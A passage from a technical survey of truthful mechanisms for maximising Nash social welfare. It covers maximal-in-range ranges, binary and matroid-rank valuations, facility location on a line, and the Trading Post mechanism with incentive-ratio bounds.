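| lamp | desk and rug | 8 | 5 | 40 | 5.71 | 1.43 |
| rug | desk and lamp | 8 | 7 | 56 | 8 | 2 |

The mechanism chooses the last row, which is also the row where both players keep the most. Dan pays nothing because no other allocation in the range would be better for Carol. The best of all eight allocations would give Carol only the desk, for a product of 64, so the restriction leaves NSW about 6 per cent below the maximum.

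For any two goods, each of the four ways to divide them between the players appears in exactly one of the four rows. Drawing a row at random therefore assigns any two goods as if by separate coin tosses, which is called pairwise independence. Pairwise independence guarantees a ratio of 2 for two players with XOS valuations, where a bundle's value is the highest that any of several additive valuations gives it.

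To prove this, let A and B be the bundles that Alice and Bob receive in the allocation with the highest NSW. Let a(g) be the value of good g in the plan that Alice uses for A, and b(h) the value of good h in the plan that Bob uses for B. In any other allocation, a player could still use the same plan, so her value is at least what that plan assigns to the goods she receives. The product of the players' values is therefore at least the sum of

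a(g) × b(h)

over all pairs in which Alice receives the good g from A and Bob receives the good h from B. Since A and B don't overlap, g and h are always different goods, and a quarter of the allocations in the range give g to Alice and h to Bob. The average product over the range is thus at least a quarter of the sum over all such pairs, which is a quarter of the highest possible product. At least one allocation must reach the average, and its NSW is at least half of the maximum.

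For n players, the same argument requires a range in which any n goods are allocated as if each went to a player chosen independently at random. The average product is then at least 1/nⁿ of the highest, which gives a ratio of n. Dobzinski and colleagues build such a range from polynomials. The organiser picks a prime number q no smaller than the number of goods, m, and considers all polynomials with n coefficients between 0 and q − 1. For each polynomial p, he reduces p(j) modulo q and then modulo n, and the result determines who gets good j. For any n goods and any n values modulo q, exactly one polynomial takes those values at those goods, so all combinations of values occur equally often. Because q isn't a multiple of n, some players come up slightly more often than others, and the proven ratio is (1 + ε)n, where ε can be as small as the organiser likes.

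The range contains about mⁿ allocations. With three players and 20 goods, that is about 12,000 allocations instead of 3.5 billion, but with ten players it is about 41 trillion. For subadditive valuations, the ratio rises to the order of n log m, because an XOS valuation can approximate a subadditive one only to within a factor of order log m.

### Random bundles for many players

When there are many players, Dobzinski and colleagues combine two simpler kinds of allocation, each suited to a different number of players. The first gives every player a single good. If a player's bundle in the optimal allocation contains k goods and her valuation is subadditive, at least one of those goods is worth at least 1/k of the bundle. The bundles contain m/n goods on average, and the geometric mean of their sizes is no larger than this average, so the best allocation of single goods has a ratio of at most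 m/n.

The other kind assigns each good at random to one of n² bundles, then gives each player one bundle. By subadditivity, for each player at least one of these bundles contains a part of the player's best bundle that is worth at least 1/n² of the whole. The guarantee can fail only if two players need the same bundle. Any two players do so with probability 1/n², and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair does so is below one half. The ratio is therefore at most n² with probability above one half. Ten independent draws reduce the chance of failure to less than one in a thousand, and the mechanism stays truthful if the organiser merges the ranges.

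In both cases, the organiser only has to match players with goods or bundles to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their values. Fast algorithms for such matching problems have existed for decades, so the whole mechanism runs in polynomial time. Its ratio is the smaller of m/n and n², which never exceeds m^(2/3).

| Players dividing 1,000 goods | Ratio with single goods | Ratio with n² bundles | Guaranteed ratio |
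|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 | 2,500 | 20 |

A more elaborate range brings the ratio down to about √m, up to a logarithmic factor. The organiser divides the goods at random into 2n bundles and lets each player have either a bundle or a single good from outside the bundles that others receive. Some players have a single good worth at least a fraction of order 1/(n log² m) of their best bundle, and they can take that good. Everyone else's value is spread over many goods, so a random bundle almost certainly contains close to its proportional share of that value, again up to logarithmic factors. At most n of the 2n bundles contain a good that somebody takes separately, which leaves enough intact bundles for all the other players.

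To run this mechanism, the organiser needs to know only what each single good and each of the 2n bundles is worth to each player. But choosing the best allocation is no longer a simple matching problem, because handing out a bundle makes the single goods in it unavailable. Dobzinski and colleagues try every way to choose which players get bundles and which bundles to hand out, which means about 30 million combinations for 10 players and more than 10²⁵ for 32. They leave open whether a truthful mechanism can reach a ratio of order √m in polynomial time.

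### The limit for maximal-in-range mechanisms

For a fixed number of players, the short list of allocations is about the best that maximal-in-range mechanisms can do in polynomial time. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that, even for additive valuations, no such mechanism can guarantee a ratio below n by any fixed margin unless NP is contained in P/poly. Few complexity theorists believe that it is, because every problem in NP would then have a fast algorithm that may consult a short piece of advice for each input length.

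The proof adapts a method from *VC v. VCG* (Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2009) for mechanisms that maximise the sum of the values. It shows that a range must be very large to give a good approximation ratio, and that a very large range contains a hard problem the mechanism has to solve exactly.

Suppose there are two players and 1,000 goods, and a coin toss decides which player values each good at 1 while the other values it at 0. Each player wants about 500 goods, so the maximum NSW is about 500. A mechanism with a ratio of 5/3 must reach an NSW of about 300, which requires the players to receive a combined total of about 600 goods they want. But an allocation fixed in advance gives, on average, only 500 goods to the player who wants them, and the chance that it does so for at least 600 is less than one in 480 million. The mechanism's range must therefore contain hundreds of millions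 of allocations to achieve this ratio for most outcomes of the coin tosses, and doubling the number of goods roughly squares the required size.

A range shatters a set of goods if it contains every possible way of dividing that set between the two players. The four allocations for Carol and Dan shatter each pair of goods but not all three. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a range that grows exponentially with the number of goods must shatter some set whose size is a fixed fraction of that number. (The lemma covers ranges that hand out every good. For ranges that withhold some, Mossel and colleagues had to extend it.)

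Now suppose the players value only the goods in the shattered set. The mechanism always picks the best allocation in its range, and the range contains every division of these goods, so the mechanism finds the exact maximum NSW. If it runs in polynomial time, it solves the Partition problem in polynomial time. The lemma shows that a shattered set exists but not how to find it, so the solver receives a list of the goods in the set as the advice in P/poly. If there are more than two players, the solver gives each additional player a valuation under which she wants just one good, and tries every choice of those goods.

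*Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension* (2014) proves a similar limit for the sum of values in combinatorial auctions. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism can guarantee a ratio of m^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. The paper considers single-minded bidders, and the problem is easy to solve when there are only a few of them, so the proof has to shatter goods among many bidders rather than two.

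The limit on NSW relies on an embedded problem that is hard only when values have many digits. It therefore does not apply to a few players who each distribute 1,000 points, and the organiser can run the exact mechanism for them. The limit also covers only maximal-in-range mechanisms. Some truthful mechanisms with percentage fees fall outside this class, and one of them might do better. Researchers have proved limits for all truthful mechanisms when payments are ordinary and the goal is to maximise the sum of values, but Dobzinski and colleagues do not know how to obtain such limits for NSW with percentage fees. The bound of 1.0761, by contrast, applies to every polynomial-time method, truthful or not.

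### The price of truthfulness

For additive valuations, much better ratios are possible when players report honestly. An algorithm from 2018 guarantees a ratio of e^(1/e) ≈ 1.445 for any number of players. *A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm* (Viswanathan, July 2026) was the first paper to improve on this ratio, by a positive constant that its theorem does not specify.

The new algorithm first solves a relaxed problem in which each player holds fractions of several bundles, then hands out whole goods at random, using these fractions as probabilities. Earlier researchers had shown that this second step lowers the expected logarithm of a player's value by at most 1/e. Viswanathan observed that the loss gets close to 1/e only for players whose fractions of very valuable goods add up to 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent of one good) and whose other holdings are worth far less. If most players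 fit this pattern, the algorithm assigns the valuable goods first, then shifts small goods from players who received a valuable one to players who did not.

For richer valuations, the results depend on what the organiser can ask. In a value query, the organiser asks a player what a bundle is worth to her. In a demand query, the organiser sets a price for every good and asks which bundle she would buy. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a ratio of 3.56 for submodular valuations. For subadditive valuations, *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023) uses demand queries to guarantee a ratio that doesn't grow with the number of players or goods.

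The table compares the best known polynomial-time guarantees, leaving out terms that can be made arbitrarily small.

| Players and valuations | If everyone is honest | Truthful with percentage fees |
|---|---|---|
| two players, additive | 1 | 2 |
| fixed number n, additive | 1 | n |
| fixed number n, submodular | 1.58 | n |
| any number, additive | just under 1.445 | m^(2/3) |
| any number, submodular | 3.56 | m^(2/3) |
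| any number, subadditive, value queries | order of √m | m^(2/3) |
| any number, subadditive, demand queries | 375,000 | m^(2/3) |

For ten players with additive valuations dividing 1,000 goods, requiring truthfulness worsens the polynomial-time guarantee from under 1.445 to 100. The gap is much smaller for subadditive valuations if the organiser can use only value queries, because even honest answers then reveal too little. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Binary XOS and Binary Subadditive Valuations* (2021) proves this with an example in which each of n players has a secret favourite bundle worth n to her. Without these favourites, the maximum NSW would be far lower, but almost every query would get the same answer. Finding the favourites, or even getting within a ratio of n^(1−ε), therefore takes exponentially many queries. Chen and colleagues trace a similar bound for XOS valuations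 to earlier work.

Demand queries get around this obstacle, but so far the advantage is mostly theoretical. The proven constant for subadditive valuations is 375,000, which is smaller than m^(2/3) only when there are more than about 230 million goods. With fewer goods, the truthful mechanism has the better guarantee, although the constant comes from a loose analysis and the algorithm may do far better in practice. Chen and colleagues also show that giving players unequal weights can make the problem harder. Their algorithm keeps a constant ratio when the weights are similar, but the ratio can grow to the order of √n when one player has almost all the weight. Nobody yet knows whether demand queries would also improve the ratios of truthful mechanisms with percentage fees.

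## Valuations simple enough for honesty to cost nothing

If players either want a good or don't, and care only about how many wanted goods they get, a truthful mechanism can maximise NSW exactly, in polynomial time and without payments.

### Goods that players want or don't want

Under these valuations, called binary additive, every good is worth either 1 or 0 to a player. They suit problems where people can say which goods they could use but have little reason to prefer one of them over another. In *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige give the example of art students who apply for shifts as museum guides, where each student wants as many as possible of the shifts she can work.

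Suppose Alice can work from Monday to Wednesday, Bob from Monday to Thursday, and Carol on Thursday and Friday. There is one shift a day, and nobody can work on Saturday. The highest possible product of their shift counts is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, and any of the three could be the one who gets only one shift.

Halpern, Psomas, Procaccia and Shah break such ties in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* with a priority order that the organiser fixes in advance. Their rule has three parts:

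1. Find the allocations that give as many players as possible a positive value and, among those, have the highest product of positive values.
2. Among these, choose one that is best for the first player in the order, then for the second, and so on.
3. Give each good only to a player who reports wanting it, and discard goods that nobody wants.

If the order is Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice and Bob get two shifts each and Carol gets Friday. The table shows possible outcomes if Carol misreports.

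| Carol reports | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets | Shifts Carol can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, Friday (honest) | Monday, Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday | Friday | 1 |
| Friday | Monday, Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday | Friday | 1 |
| Thursday | Monday, Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | 1 |
| Thursday, Friday, Saturday | Monday, Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday | Friday, Saturday | 1 |

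The third row shows why the museum must leave unclaimed shifts empty. If it gave them to Carol, she could report only Thursday and get both Thursday and Friday. Halpern and colleagues proved that no way of breaking ties makes NSW maximisation truthful if the organiser must hand out every good.

The priority order must not depend on the reports either. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige consider three players who all want the same two goods, under a rule that breaks ties in favour of players who ask for only one. If the first two players are honest and would otherwise get the goods, the third can gain one by pretending to want only that good.

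### Why lying does not help

The proof uses chains of goods. Suppose Bob holds a good that Carol wants, and Carol holds one that Alice wants. If each passes that good on, Bob has one fewer, Alice has one more, and Carol has as many as before. In the allocation the rule chooses, no chain can lead from one player to another who has at least two fewer goods, because passing the goods along it would improve the allocation. A chain also cannot lead to a player who has exactly one fewer good and comes earlier in the priority order.

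Suppose Carol adds a good g to her report. If she doesn't receive g, the new allocation was already possible under her old report, so her total stays the same. If she does receive g, her total cannot fall and can rise by at most one.

Carol's total cannot fall. Suppose it did. Then some of the goods that changed hands form a chain from Carol to a player who gained, say Alice. The rule did not pass goods along this chain before the change, so Carol had at most one good more than Alice. It does not pass them back after the change, so Alice now has at most one more than Carol. Since Carol lost at least one good and Alice gained at least one, Carol must have been exactly one ahead before and Alice must be exactly one ahead now. Each would then have to come before the other in the priority order, which is impossible. Carol's total also cannot rise by two or more, because at least one chain leading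 to her would not involve g, and a similar comparison would give a contradiction.

Hiding a wanted good therefore cannot help, since adding it back to the report never lowers a player's total. Claiming an unwanted good can raise her total by one, but only if she receives it, as Carol does with Saturday. If she claims several, each one she receives adds at most one, and the others make no difference. Combining both kinds of lie fails for the same reasons.

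Halpern and colleagues prove that no group of players can all gain by lying together. However, a player can sometimes lie to help a friend without losing anything herself. Suppose Alice wants goods a and b, Bob wants only a, and Carol wants only b. With the same priority order, Alice gets b and Bob gets a. If Alice claims to want only a, she gets a, Carol gets b, and Bob gets nothing. *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* (2022) extends the guarantee against group lying to players with unequal entitlements, using a weighted version of the rule.

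In this setting, maximising NSW selects the same allocations as maximising the smallest value, then the second smallest, and so on, so the result gives no reason to prefer NSW to that Rawlsian objective. Other allocations can also be fair and efficient. A 2026 paper by Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, also called *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, gives an example with eight goods, where one player wants the first four and the other wants the last six. Maximising NSW gives each player four goods, but giving the first player two and the second six is also Pareto optimal and envy-free.

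Maximising NSW is the only choice for a rule that must meet five conditions across all possible reports. The rule must be truthful and envy-free up to one good, and the names of the goods must not affect the players' values. It must hand out exactly the goods that somebody wants. The allocation must not change when a player stops wanting a good that she did not receive. Dropping any one of these conditions admits other rules.

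### Limits on how many goods a player can use

Many guides could not work every shift they are free for. Suppose the museum has morning and afternoon shifts and Alice can work only one a day. Monday morning, Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning are each worth 1 to her on their own, but together they are worth only 2. Her value for a bundle is the largest number of shifts in it that she could work.

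Such a valuation is called matroid-rank if the workable sets meet two conditions. Every subset of a workable set must be workable, and if one workable set is smaller than another, the player must be able to add some shift from the larger set to the smaller one and still work all the shifts in the resulting set. Limits of one shift a day and four a week meet both conditions. Matroid-rank valuations are exactly the submodular valuations in which each additional good adds either 0 or 1 to the total value.

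Babaioff, Ezra and Feige prove that NSW maximisation can still be truthful for these valuations. For every k, their mechanism gives the k worst-off players at least as much value in total as any other allocation would give its k worst-off players. They show that such an allocation always exists, and that it maximises both NSW and the sum of the values. The mechanism breaks ties by a fixed priority order and never gives a player a shift that she couldn't use alongside her others. For binary additive valuations, it is the same as Halpern and colleagues' rule.

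Barman and Verma (2021), in *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations*, prove that under this mechanism, too, no group of players can lie so that every member gains. They also show that a mechanism that gives players only goods they can use is truthful exactly when it meets two conditions. If a player removes one good from consideration in her report, the number of goods she receives must stay the same or fall by one. If she removes only goods that she did not receive, that number must stay the same.

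A player can now misreport which combinations she can work, as well as which shifts. Suppose she lies and receives some bundle, and let X be a largest subset of it that she can actually work. By the two conditions, she would still get all of X if she restricted her false report to X. Her false and true valuations agree on X, since every shift in X counts under both. Extending her report from X to her full true valuation never lowers the number of shifts she gets, so if she reports truthfully she gets at least as many as X contains.

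Maximising NSW no longer guarantees everybody's maximin share, as it does for binary additive valuations. Suppose there are two weekend shifts and four weekday shifts. Alice wants only the weekend shifts, while Bob can work at most one weekend shift and two weekday shifts. The product of their values is highest, at 2 × 2 = 4, when Alice works both weekend shifts and Bob works two weekday shifts. But Bob's maximin share is 3, because he could divide the six shifts into two bundles each worth 3 to him. Barman and Verma show that no truthful, Pareto optimal mechanism can always give everybody their maximin share if the value each player receives must not depend on how the goods are numbered.

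### Where the approach breaks down

A guide who could spend the season in either of two towns, but not both, does not have a matroid-rank valuation, because once she has a shift in the first town, she can't add any of the shifts she could have worked in the second. Her value for a bundle is the number of shifts it contains in whichever town has more. This valuation is XOS, and it is dichotomous because each additional shift adds either 0 or 1.

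Suppose there are three shifts in the first town and one in the second. If Alice and Bob can both work only in the first town, maximising NSW gives one of them, say Alice, two shifts and the other one. If Alice could work in either town but not both, maximising NSW would give her the single shift in the second town and Bob all three in the first, since 1 × 3 exceeds 2 × 1. She would therefore hide that she can work in the second town. This violates Barman and Verma's first condition, which applies to dichotomous XOS valuations too, because removing a good from her report raises her total from one to two. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige note that lotteries do not help, because if both players report only the first town, at least one of them gets an average of 1.5 shifts or more.

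Babaioff, Ezra and Feige prove that, for two players with dichotomous XOS valuations, no deterministic truthful mechanism without payments can guarantee more than 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.794 of the maximum NSW. To see why, suppose a mechanism guarantees 80 per cent, and the first town has 1,000 shifts and the second 399.

If both players report that they can work only in the first town, the maximum NSW is 500, so the mechanism must reach at least 400. The players then have at least 800 shifts in total, so one of them, say Alice, has at least 400. If she can really work in either town, reporting this truthfully must also give her a value of at least 400. The second town has too few shifts for that, so she must get at least 400 in the first. Bob can work only there, so the two share 1,000 shifts and NSW is at most 500. Sending Alice to the second town would give an NSW of √(399 × 1,000) ≈ 632, so the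 mechanism achieves at most about 79 per cent of the maximum.

In general, if a mechanism guarantees a fraction c of the best NSW and the first town has N shifts, the second town can have just under cN/2 shifts. The best NSW is then about N√(c/2), while the mechanism reaches at most N/2. So c√(c/2) ≤ 1/2, which means c ≤ 2^(−1/3), an approximation ratio of at least 1.26. The argument compares only the shifts that Alice receives, so it doesn't apply if the organiser can charge for them.

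### When wanted goods differ slightly in value

Agents who slightly prefer some goods to others can gain by lying to a mechanism that maximises NSW. Suppose Alice and Bob both value one good at 1 and another at 1 + ε. To keep NSW above zero, the mechanism must give each of them one good, so one of them, say Alice, gets the less valuable one. If she claims it is worthless to her, the only allocation with positive NSW gives her the better good. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige use this example to show that no truthful mechanism, even a randomised one, can always maximise NSW.

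The example shows that no deterministic truthful mechanism without payments can achieve a finite approximation ratio for any positive ε, however small. When ε is zero, the best ratio is 1. A small payment can help, because Alice gains nothing by lying if the better good costs ε more than the other.

The incentive to lie is small too. If the organiser ignores the differences and uses the binary rule, a lie can't increase the number of wanted goods a player gets, so it can raise her value by a factor of at most 1 + ε. But if Alice and Bob both lie and claim to want only the better good, one of them gets it, the organiser discards the other good, and NSW is zero.

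For additive valuations, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige remove even this small incentive with a lottery. The lottery sets aside one or two random goods, allocates the rest by the binary rule with a random priority order, and then hands out the reserved goods in reverse order. A player who misreports which goods she wants loses a whole good with probability at least 1/(nm²), for n players and m goods, unless no other player wants any of the goods she wants. This expected loss outweighs the possible gain if ε is below 1/(nm³), or 1/3,000 for three players and ten goods. The lottery is envy-free up to one good to within a factor of 1 + ε, but it cannot guarantee a high NSW in every draw, because the example with two goods also applies to it.

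The general conflict returns when valuations are more varied. Halpern and colleagues point out that even with only three possible values for goods, serial dictatorship is the only rule that is both truthful and Pareto optimal.

### A public valuation with private multipliers

The organiser can also allow private values to differ widely if he already knows how each player compares the goods. In the advertising model of Barman and colleagues, for example, only the value of a click, vᵢ, is private, and the public click counts w determine the best division.

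Suppose three slots attract 900, 600 and 400 clicks an hour, and a click is worth 5 cents to one advertiser and 2 cents to another. The best division puts the 900-click slot in one bundle and the other two slots, with 1,000 clicks between them, in the other. If the first advertiser gets the larger bundle, the advertisers' values are 5,000 and 1,800 cents. If the second gets it, they are 4,500 and 2,000 cents. The product is 9,000,000 in both cases, so NSW is 3,000 cents. The organiser could therefore assign the bundles by coin toss, without asking either advertiser what a click is worth.

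The mechanism of Barman and colleagues instead gives the larger bundle to the higher bidder. A suitable price for that bundle is the other advertiser's bid for the 100 extra clicks. The first advertiser then pays 200 cents and keeps 4,800, compared with 4,500 from the smaller bundle. The second keeps 1,800 by bidding honestly, but would keep only 1,500 if it overbid to get the larger bundle, because it would have to pay 500 cents.

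Because w is the same for everyone, the organiser can get arbitrarily close to the maximum NSW in polynomial time. Truthfulness does not require a common w, since the private multipliers still cancel if some slots suit one advertiser better and everybody knows by how much. However, the organiser can then no longer swap the bundles freely, and finding the best division can be as hard as for general additive valuations.

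This restriction tolerates small errors much better than the binary one. Suppose each advertiser's true value for every slot can differ from vᵢ × w by a factor of up to 1.1 in either direction. If the organiser ignores these differences and assigns the bundles without using bids, nobody has a reason to lie. Each value is off by a factor of at most 1.1, both in the chosen division and in the best one, so the approximation ratio is at most 1.1² = 1.21.

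### One facility on a line

Some choices affect everybody, such as the temperature of a classroom, the deadline for a project or the site of a water treatment plant on a river. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) represents the options as points between 0 and 1. Each player has a favourite point, and her value for the chosen point is 1 minus its distance from her favourite.

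Maximising NSW is not truthful here. Suppose a classroom thermostat ranges from 15 to 25 degrees. If Alice wants 15 and Bob wants 20, the best compromise is 17.5, but Bob can get 20 by claiming to want 25.

Walsh shows that a simple truthful rule keeps the ratio to at most 2. If people want temperatures on both sides of 20 degrees, the midpoint of the range, the rule chooses 20. If they all want less, it chooses the highest request, and if they all want more, it chooses the lowest. Suppose Alice wants 17 degrees and Bob wants 19, so the rule chooses 19. Bob has what he wants, and if Alice lied, she could only raise the temperature or leave it unchanged. When the rule chooses 20, a false report can likewise only leave the temperature unchanged or move it further from what the person wants.

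The chosen temperature is never more than half the range away from anybody's favourite, so every value, and therefore NSW, is at least 1/2. Since NSW can't exceed 1, the best possible NSW is at most twice what the rule achieves, and the ratio can approach 2 in large groups. If nine people want 15 degrees and one wants 20, the rule chooses 20, although 15 would give an NSW 1.74 times as high.

Choosing the median request is also truthful and maximises the sum of the values, but its approximation ratio for NSW is unbounded. If two people want 15 degrees and one wants 25, the median is 15, so the third person's value is zero and the NSW is also zero. A temperature of 20 would give everyone a value of 1/2.

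Walsh also proves that no deterministic, truthful and Pareto optimal rule that treats all players alike can guarantee a ratio below 3/(2√2) ≈ 1.06. Hervé Moulin showed that any such rule for two players chooses the median of their requests and some fixed point a. Suppose a is at most 1/2, and the players want a and 1. The rule chooses a, so their values are 1 and a, and NSW is √a. The midpoint would give an NSW of (1 + a)/2. Over this range of a, the ratio is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals 3/(2√2). If a is above 1/2, the mirror image of this example gives the same bound.

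For two players, the midpoint rule achieves this bound. It always chooses a point between their favourites, where the sum of their values is fixed and the highest possible NSW is half that sum. Since both values are between 1/2 and 1, the worst case is 1/2 and 1. For larger groups, the best possible ratio is unknown. Walsh finds that the midpoint rule does better than a well-known lottery that chooses the lowest request with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4, and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. With four or more players, the lottery's ratio for expected NSW can approach 4.

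The midpoint rule stays truthful even if comfort falls faster for some people than for others, or faster in one direction than the other, as long as moving further from a person's favourite temperature never makes her better off. The guarantee depends more on how fast comfort falls. If a temperature five degrees from someone's favourite were worth only a tenth as much to her as the favourite, the ratio could approach 10.

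The rule stops being truthful if somebody has two separate favourites. Suppose a team has to choose a deadline within the next ten weeks. Everybody else wants week 8. Alice most wants week 2, but she is on holiday in week 5, so she prefers week 6 to week 5. If she honestly reports week 2, the rule chooses week 5, the midpoint. If she reports week 6, all the requests are later than the midpoint, and the rule chooses the earliest, week 6.

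## Asking for less than dominant-strategy honesty

Under a truthful mechanism, a player cannot gain by lying even if she knows exactly what everyone else will report. Few players know that much, so an organiser might accept a weaker guarantee. Let U(b, w) be the true value of what a player receives when she reports b and the others report w, and let v be her honest report. Without money, truthfulness requires U(v, w) ≥ U(b, w) for every b and every w. There are four common ways to relax this requirement.

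- Good equilibria: the organiser stops asking for honesty. He requires high NSW in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of reports or bids from which no player can gain by changing only her own.
- A bounded incentive ratio: r × U(v, w) ≥ U(b, w) for every b and w, so no lie multiplies a player's value by more than r.
- No obvious manipulations: no lie improves a player's worst case or her best case. The minimum of U(v, w) over all w is at least the minimum of U(b, w), and likewise for the maximum.
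- Bayesian truthfulness: the average of U(v, w) is at least the average of U(b, w), when the others report honestly and their values follow a known probability distribution.

### Splitting a budget at the Trading Post

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the Trading Post mechanism in 1977. Each player splits one unit of token money over the divisible goods instead of reporting values, and receives a fraction of each good equal to her share of the total spending on it. The tokens have no other use, so players spend them all.

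Suppose Alice values two goods at 3 and 1, and Bob values them at 1 and 3. The maximum NSW is 3, reached when each player gets their favourite good. This would happen if each spent their whole token on their favourite, but those bids are not an equilibrium. Since nobody else is bidding on the first good, Alice could spend almost nothing on it, still get all of it, and use the rest of her token to buy nearly half of the second good.

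In equilibrium, Alice cannot gain by moving a small part of her token from one good to the other. The value she gains per extra token spent on a good is her value for it times Bob's spending on it, divided by the square of the total spending. If Alice spends a on the first good and Bob, by symmetry, spends 1 − a on it, the total spending on each good is 1. Alice's gains per extra token on the two goods are then 3(1 − a) and a, which must be equal, so a = 3/4. Each player gets three quarters of their favourite good and a quarter of the other, worth 2.5. Alice would get 2.4 if she split her token equally or spent all of it on the first good. The approximation ratio is 3/2.5 = 1.2.

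In the earlier example, Alice values two divisible goods at 3 and 1, and Bob values each at 1. In equilibrium, Alice receives a value of about 2.11 and Bob about 1.08. The resulting NSW is 1.51, compared with a maximum of 1.73. An equal split achieves 1.41 and Partial Allocation achieves 1.06.

Brânzei and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 2 in every equilibrium, for any number of players with concave valuations. Let x* be the allocation with the highest NSW. While the others keep their spending fixed, player i could rearrange her token to buy a scaled-down copy of her bundle in x*, with a fraction αᵢ of everything in it. By concavity, the copy is worth at least αᵢ times the full bundle, so in equilibrium she must already have at least that much. To get the copy, she pays for a fraction αᵢx*ᵢⱼ of each good j. If pⱼ is the equilibrium spending on good j, her change adds at most one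 token to the spending on all goods together, so

1 ≤ αᵢ × (Σⱼ x*ᵢⱼ pⱼ + 1).

Hence 1/αᵢ is at most 1 + Σⱼ x*ᵢⱼ pⱼ. When we add this up over all the players, the sums come to the total spending, which is n tokens. The factors by which players fall short of x* therefore average at most 2, and their geometric mean cannot exceed their average. (A player with αᵢ above 1 does not fall short at all.)

The worst known equilibrium has a ratio of e^(1/e) ≈ 1.445. In a large group, about 37 per cent of the players each want only one good of their own. Each of the other players also has a good, which they can secure with a tiny bid because almost nobody competes for it. They spend the rest of their tokens on the first group's goods, though they barely value them. This raises the total spending on each of those goods to about e tokens, so the players who want them get only 1/e of what they would otherwise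 get.

### The same game with reported valuations

The organiser could instead ask players for their valuations and maximise the NSW calculated from those reports. Brânzei and colleagues call this the Fisher market mechanism, because it computes the outcome of a market with equal budgets. For additive valuations, its equilibrium ratio has the same bounds as the Trading Post's, 1.445 and 2. For perfect complements, which players need in fixed proportions, the ratio is n.

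Suppose, for example, that each of ten players needs a different good and nothing else, but all of them claim to need all ten goods in equal amounts. Each then gets a tenth of every good, though the best allocation would give each player all of the good she needs. No player can gain by changing only her own report. If u is the largest fraction she receives of any good, the other nine players can share only 1 − u of each good in the proportions they claim. The product of reported utilities is therefore proportional to u(1 − u)⁹, which is highest at u = 1/10.

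In the Trading Post mechanism, the corresponding bids would not be an equilibrium. If all ten players spread their tokens evenly, any of them could move her whole token to the good she needs and raise her share of it from 1/10 to 10/19. Her move does not change how the others spend their tokens, whereas a new report in the Fisher market can change everybody's purchases.

For perfect complements, the Trading Post can get as close to the maximum NSW as the organiser likes. A player who gets more of one good than she can use will move money to the goods that limit her. In equilibrium, everyone therefore holds goods in the right proportions, and each good's price equals the total spent on it. This is also the market outcome that maximises NSW.

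This can fail when a good is abundant. Suppose Alice's computing job needs processor time and memory in equal amounts, while Bob's needs nine times as much processor time as memory. There is more than enough memory, so both keep shifting tokens towards processor time, and no equilibrium exists. A small minimum bid restores an equilibrium, in which both bid the minimum for memory and the rest for processor time, and each gets half of both goods. With m goods, a minimum bid below ε/m² tokens keeps the ratio at or below 1 + ε. According to Brânzei and colleagues, the computer scientists who designed a widely cited rule for sharing computing clusters would have preferred to maximise NSW, but rejected it because it was not truthful.

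The bounds hold at every equilibrium, so players need not coordinate on a good one, but there is no guarantee if their bids are not in equilibrium. With additive valuations, the game may have no equilibrium if only one player wants some good, because she always prefers a smaller bid for it but never a bid of zero.

Even outside equilibrium, a player who can predict the others' total spending on each good can get 1/n of everything by spending 1/(n − 1) of that amount on each good, which uses exactly one token. The organiser must also be able to divide the goods. For indivisible goods and additive valuations, he could use the fractions as lottery probabilities, but the ratio of 2 would then apply only to expected values.

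### A limit on what a lie can gain

If the organiser maximises reported NSW for divisible goods with additive valuations, no player can more than double her value by lying. This bound already followed from 2012 research on markets. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* gives a proof that also covers land or a cake, where players can misreport how their value is spread over a single good.

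The bound cannot be lower for large groups, as this example shows. Suppose Alice values three goods at 10, 9 and 0, and nine other players each value them at 0, 1 and 9. If everyone reports honestly, Alice gets the first good, worth 10 to her, and the others share the rest. If she instead claims that the first good is nearly worthless to her and that she values the other two as everyone else does, she still gets the first good but appears to gain almost nothing from it. The organiser then gives her nearly all of the second good as well, and her bundle is really worth about 19 to her. She may have to overstate the second good slightly to break ties in her favour. With n players, the same kind of example gives a factor of 2 − 1/n.

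The proof of the upper bound uses the fact that an allocation maximises NSW exactly when each good is held only by players whose utility would rise by the largest percentage if they got a little more of it. Suppose Alice lies and gets a bundle whose true value to her is V.

1. Compare each good's share of her bundle's true value with its share of the value she reported. Set aside the goods whose true share is less than half of the reported share. Since the reported shares add up to 1, these goods are truly worth less than V/2 in total.
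2. From the remaining goods, take a part S that is truly worth exactly V/2. If Alice held only S, the percentage gain from a little more of any good in it would be twice as large as when she held the whole bundle. It would therefore be at least as large as the gain she had claimed, which was enough to beat the other players.
3. If everything else in her bundle disappeared from the supply, an honest Alice would therefore get at least V/2.
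4. Putting the missing goods back cannot lower anyone's value when the organiser maximises NSW. Honesty therefore gives her at least V/2 with the full supply too.

The organiser can reduce the gain from lying by discarding part of each share. Partial Allocation leaves player i a fraction fᵢ of what she would otherwise receive. Suppose the organiser uses fᵢᶜ instead, for some c between 0 and 1. Her final value is then proportional to

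vᵢ^(1−c) × (vᵢ × P₋ᵢ)^c,

where vᵢ is her true value before discarding and P₋ᵢ is the product of the others' reported values. Honesty maximises the second factor, and a lie can at most double vᵢ, so the incentive ratio is at most 2^(1−c). Each player keeps at least e^(−c) of her value in the allocation with maximum NSW.

| c | A lie multiplies a player's value by at most | Each player is guaranteed | No deterministic mechanism with that incentive ratio can guarantee more than |
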